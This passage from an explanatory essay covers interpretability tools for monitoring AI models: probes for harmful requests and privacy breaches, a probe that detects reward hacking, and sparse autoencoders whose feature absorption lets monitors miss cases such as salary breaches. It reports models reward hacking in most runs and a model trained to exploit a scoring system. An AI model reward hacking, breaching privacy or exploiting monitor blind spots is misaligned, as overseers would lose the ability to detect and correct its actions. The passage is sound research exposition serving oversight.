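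False alarms also varied with the kind of input. The probe flagged 0.09 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from an outside collection at the stricter setting and 0.56 percent at the looser one. It flagged 2.0 and 5.7 percent, respectively, of 750 harmless questions about cybersecurity. The false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent in the privacy example is therefore optimistic, particularly for an assistant that routinely handles staff files, because many of the harmless requests it receives resemble breaches.

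The same study shows that what a probe can distinguish depends on the labels used to train it. Alfano and colleagues trained some probes with a label for each passage and others with one label for the whole session. In one matched comparison, probes with passage labels scored 0.900 at identifying harmful requests and those with session labels scored 0.641, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the probes with session labels were slightly better at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones. An overseer who wants to know whether the model complied with a harmful request or declined it therefore needs labels that separate the request from the reply.

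Both of these probes monitor something closer to a rule than a principle, because each covers one category of misuse under a written policy. Alfano and colleagues expect that extending their method to other harms will require new training data, a clear policy and a separate evaluation for each. Rakuten, a Japanese company, seems to have treated personal data similarly. In an interview summarized in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, staff of the interpretability company Goodfire describe a system at Rakuten that detects personal information in English and Japanese. The system could not be trained on real customer data, so it had to transfer from synthetic examples. But detecting personal information isn't enough to determine whether a disclosure is appropriate, since a request from the company doctor and one from a curious colleague could contain the same medical details.

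The best candidate for a deployed principle probe is one for cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction computed from simple synthetic code examples. In ordinary text, the direction responded strongly to a passage about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests and another about an image-processing system that hid information it would need later, so it is much more general than the examples that produced it. According to Goodfire, its probes also caught cheating that language models missed when reading the written reasoning, and generalized well beyond their training data.

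Both passages describe cheating, though, so they show only that the direction tracks the topic. Its value as a monitor depends on whether it also responds when the model itself cheats. Goodfire's setting is much easier than the privacy example in one respect, because cheating is more common there. Goodfire found some form of reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs by three open models. If half of all runs involved cheating, about 99 percent of the alarms from a probe as accurate as the principle probe would be correct.

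### How many features a model seems to have

All these probes require someone to decide in advance what to look for. An auditor who doesn't know which principles a model has learned might instead use a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Wang and colleagues used to find the "toxic persona" feature. It takes an activation *a* and computes

*f* = σ(*W*₁*a* + *b*₁)

*â* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

The list *f* has an entry for each feature in the autoencoder's dictionary, which usually has many more features than the activation has numbers. The function σ sets most entries to zero. The second equation rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the features that remain active. Training minimizes

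|*a* − *â*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

where the first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalizes feature activity. This second term encourages the autoencoder to explain each activation with few features, which often makes them easier for people to interpret.

The size of the dictionary affects what an auditor finds. In a small dictionary, one feature might respond to all mathematics. A larger dictionary might have separate features for algebra and geometry, a change called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied splitting with a task where the right answer is known, identifying the first letter of a word. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, the letter L had split into two features, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. The paper counted a split when adding another feature improved detection by more than 0.03 on a scale from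 0 to 1. In clear cases, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.1.

Splitting does little harm if the auditor finds all the parts. Absorption is more misleading. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S" and detected such words fairly well, scoring 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on the word "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the same information. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, it no longer affected the model's answer about the first letter.

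This happens because of the penalty on activity. Suppose *p* and *m* are perpendicular directions of length 1, with *p* representing privacy and *m* representing medical records. Every activation involving a medical record also involves privacy, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct *p* + *m*. It could use two features, each with an activity of 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or one feature with the direction (*p* + *m*)/√2 and an activity of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. The medical feature then absorbs the privacy feature, which stays inactive whenever a medical record appears.

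Chanin and colleagues showed this with artificial data. A general feature was present 25 percent of the time, and a specific feature was present 5 percent of the time, always together with the general one. The autoencoder learned a version of the general feature that was active only when the specific one was absent, so it missed a fifth of the general feature's occurrences. When the two features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered both.

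To measure absorption in language models, the researchers compared the autoencoders with linear probes:

absorption rate = absorbed cases / cases the linear probe identifies correctly

They tested hundreds of autoencoders and found absorption in every one. The rate was higher for larger dictionaries and for those that allowed fewer active features. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place. They concluded that adjusting the size or sparsity of the dictionary would not be enough to solve absorption.

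Later designs reorganize the dictionary. Matryoshka autoencoders, introduced in 2025, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation by itself. A small dictionary can't rely on a medical feature that exists only in the larger one, so its privacy feature has to stay active. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes learning the hierarchy among features directly, and uses Chanin and colleagues' methods to measure splitting and absorption. These designs may close gaps in general features, but they also make an auditor more likely to find a hierarchy, because they arrange features in one.

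The number of levels an auditor finds therefore depends partly on the tool. For the same model, one dictionary might contain a single privacy feature, while a larger one might contain features for medical records, salaries and home addresses. Chanin and colleagues define a hierarchy by co-occurrence, meaning that the specific feature is never present without the general one. This ranks features by generality but doesn't show that the general feature controls the specific one, so an auditor would still have to change the features and observe the effects.

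Because of absorption, a monitor on a general feature can also miss cases for which the dictionary has a more specific feature. In the privacy example, if 15 of the 40 breaches outside the rules involve salaries, and the dictionary has a salary feature that has absorbed privacy, the monitor misses all 15. It catches 80 percent of the other 25, so it catches 20 breaches instead of 32. The rule probe would fill a gap around medical records, but no rule covers salaries, so most of the salary breaches would get past both monitors.

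A probe trained on the activations themselves avoids this problem. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, linear probes could identify words that the main feature missed, and no autoencoder feature matched the probes overall. Autoencoders can still be useful for monitoring, because a probe can combine many features and recover information that a single feature lacks. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that such probes did better than probes on raw activations when little computing power was available for monitoring.

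For open-ended audits, some researchers now translate activations into sentences instead of lists of features. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarizes a test on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in a scoring system. AI agents with these written descriptions identified the cause without access to the training data, while agents with sparse autoencoders failed. However, the descriptions sometimes included invented details, and the results depended on which layer the researchers chose. An auditor could use the descriptions to form a hypothesis about a model's principles, but would still need interventions to test it.

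### Building the levels in

Developers could try to build separate levels into a model instead of searching for them once it is finished. Some researchers look to the brain for designs, because humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People can often cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without causing disasters and cooperate with others. If these abilities depend on the brain's architecture and learning methods, copying parts of that architecture or some of those methods might make AI systems safer. Proposals include imitating the brain's representations, training models on recordings of brain activity and using methods from neuroscience to study artificial networks.

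Neuroscience has already supplied useful methods, including the measures of geometry in the reversal-learning studies and the similarity analysis of attention heads. The case for copying the brain's architecture is weaker. Rougier and colleagues' gated layer produced cleaner rules, but at only one level above the response. Even people with healthy frontal lobes break confidences and make excuses for it, so a faithful copy of the brain's hierarchy would not guarantee that a network's principles govern its actions.

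A built-in level would at least have a known location, which would make it easier to monitor and edit. But the developer would have to prevent the same behavior from developing elsewhere in the network, as misalignment apparently did in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment.
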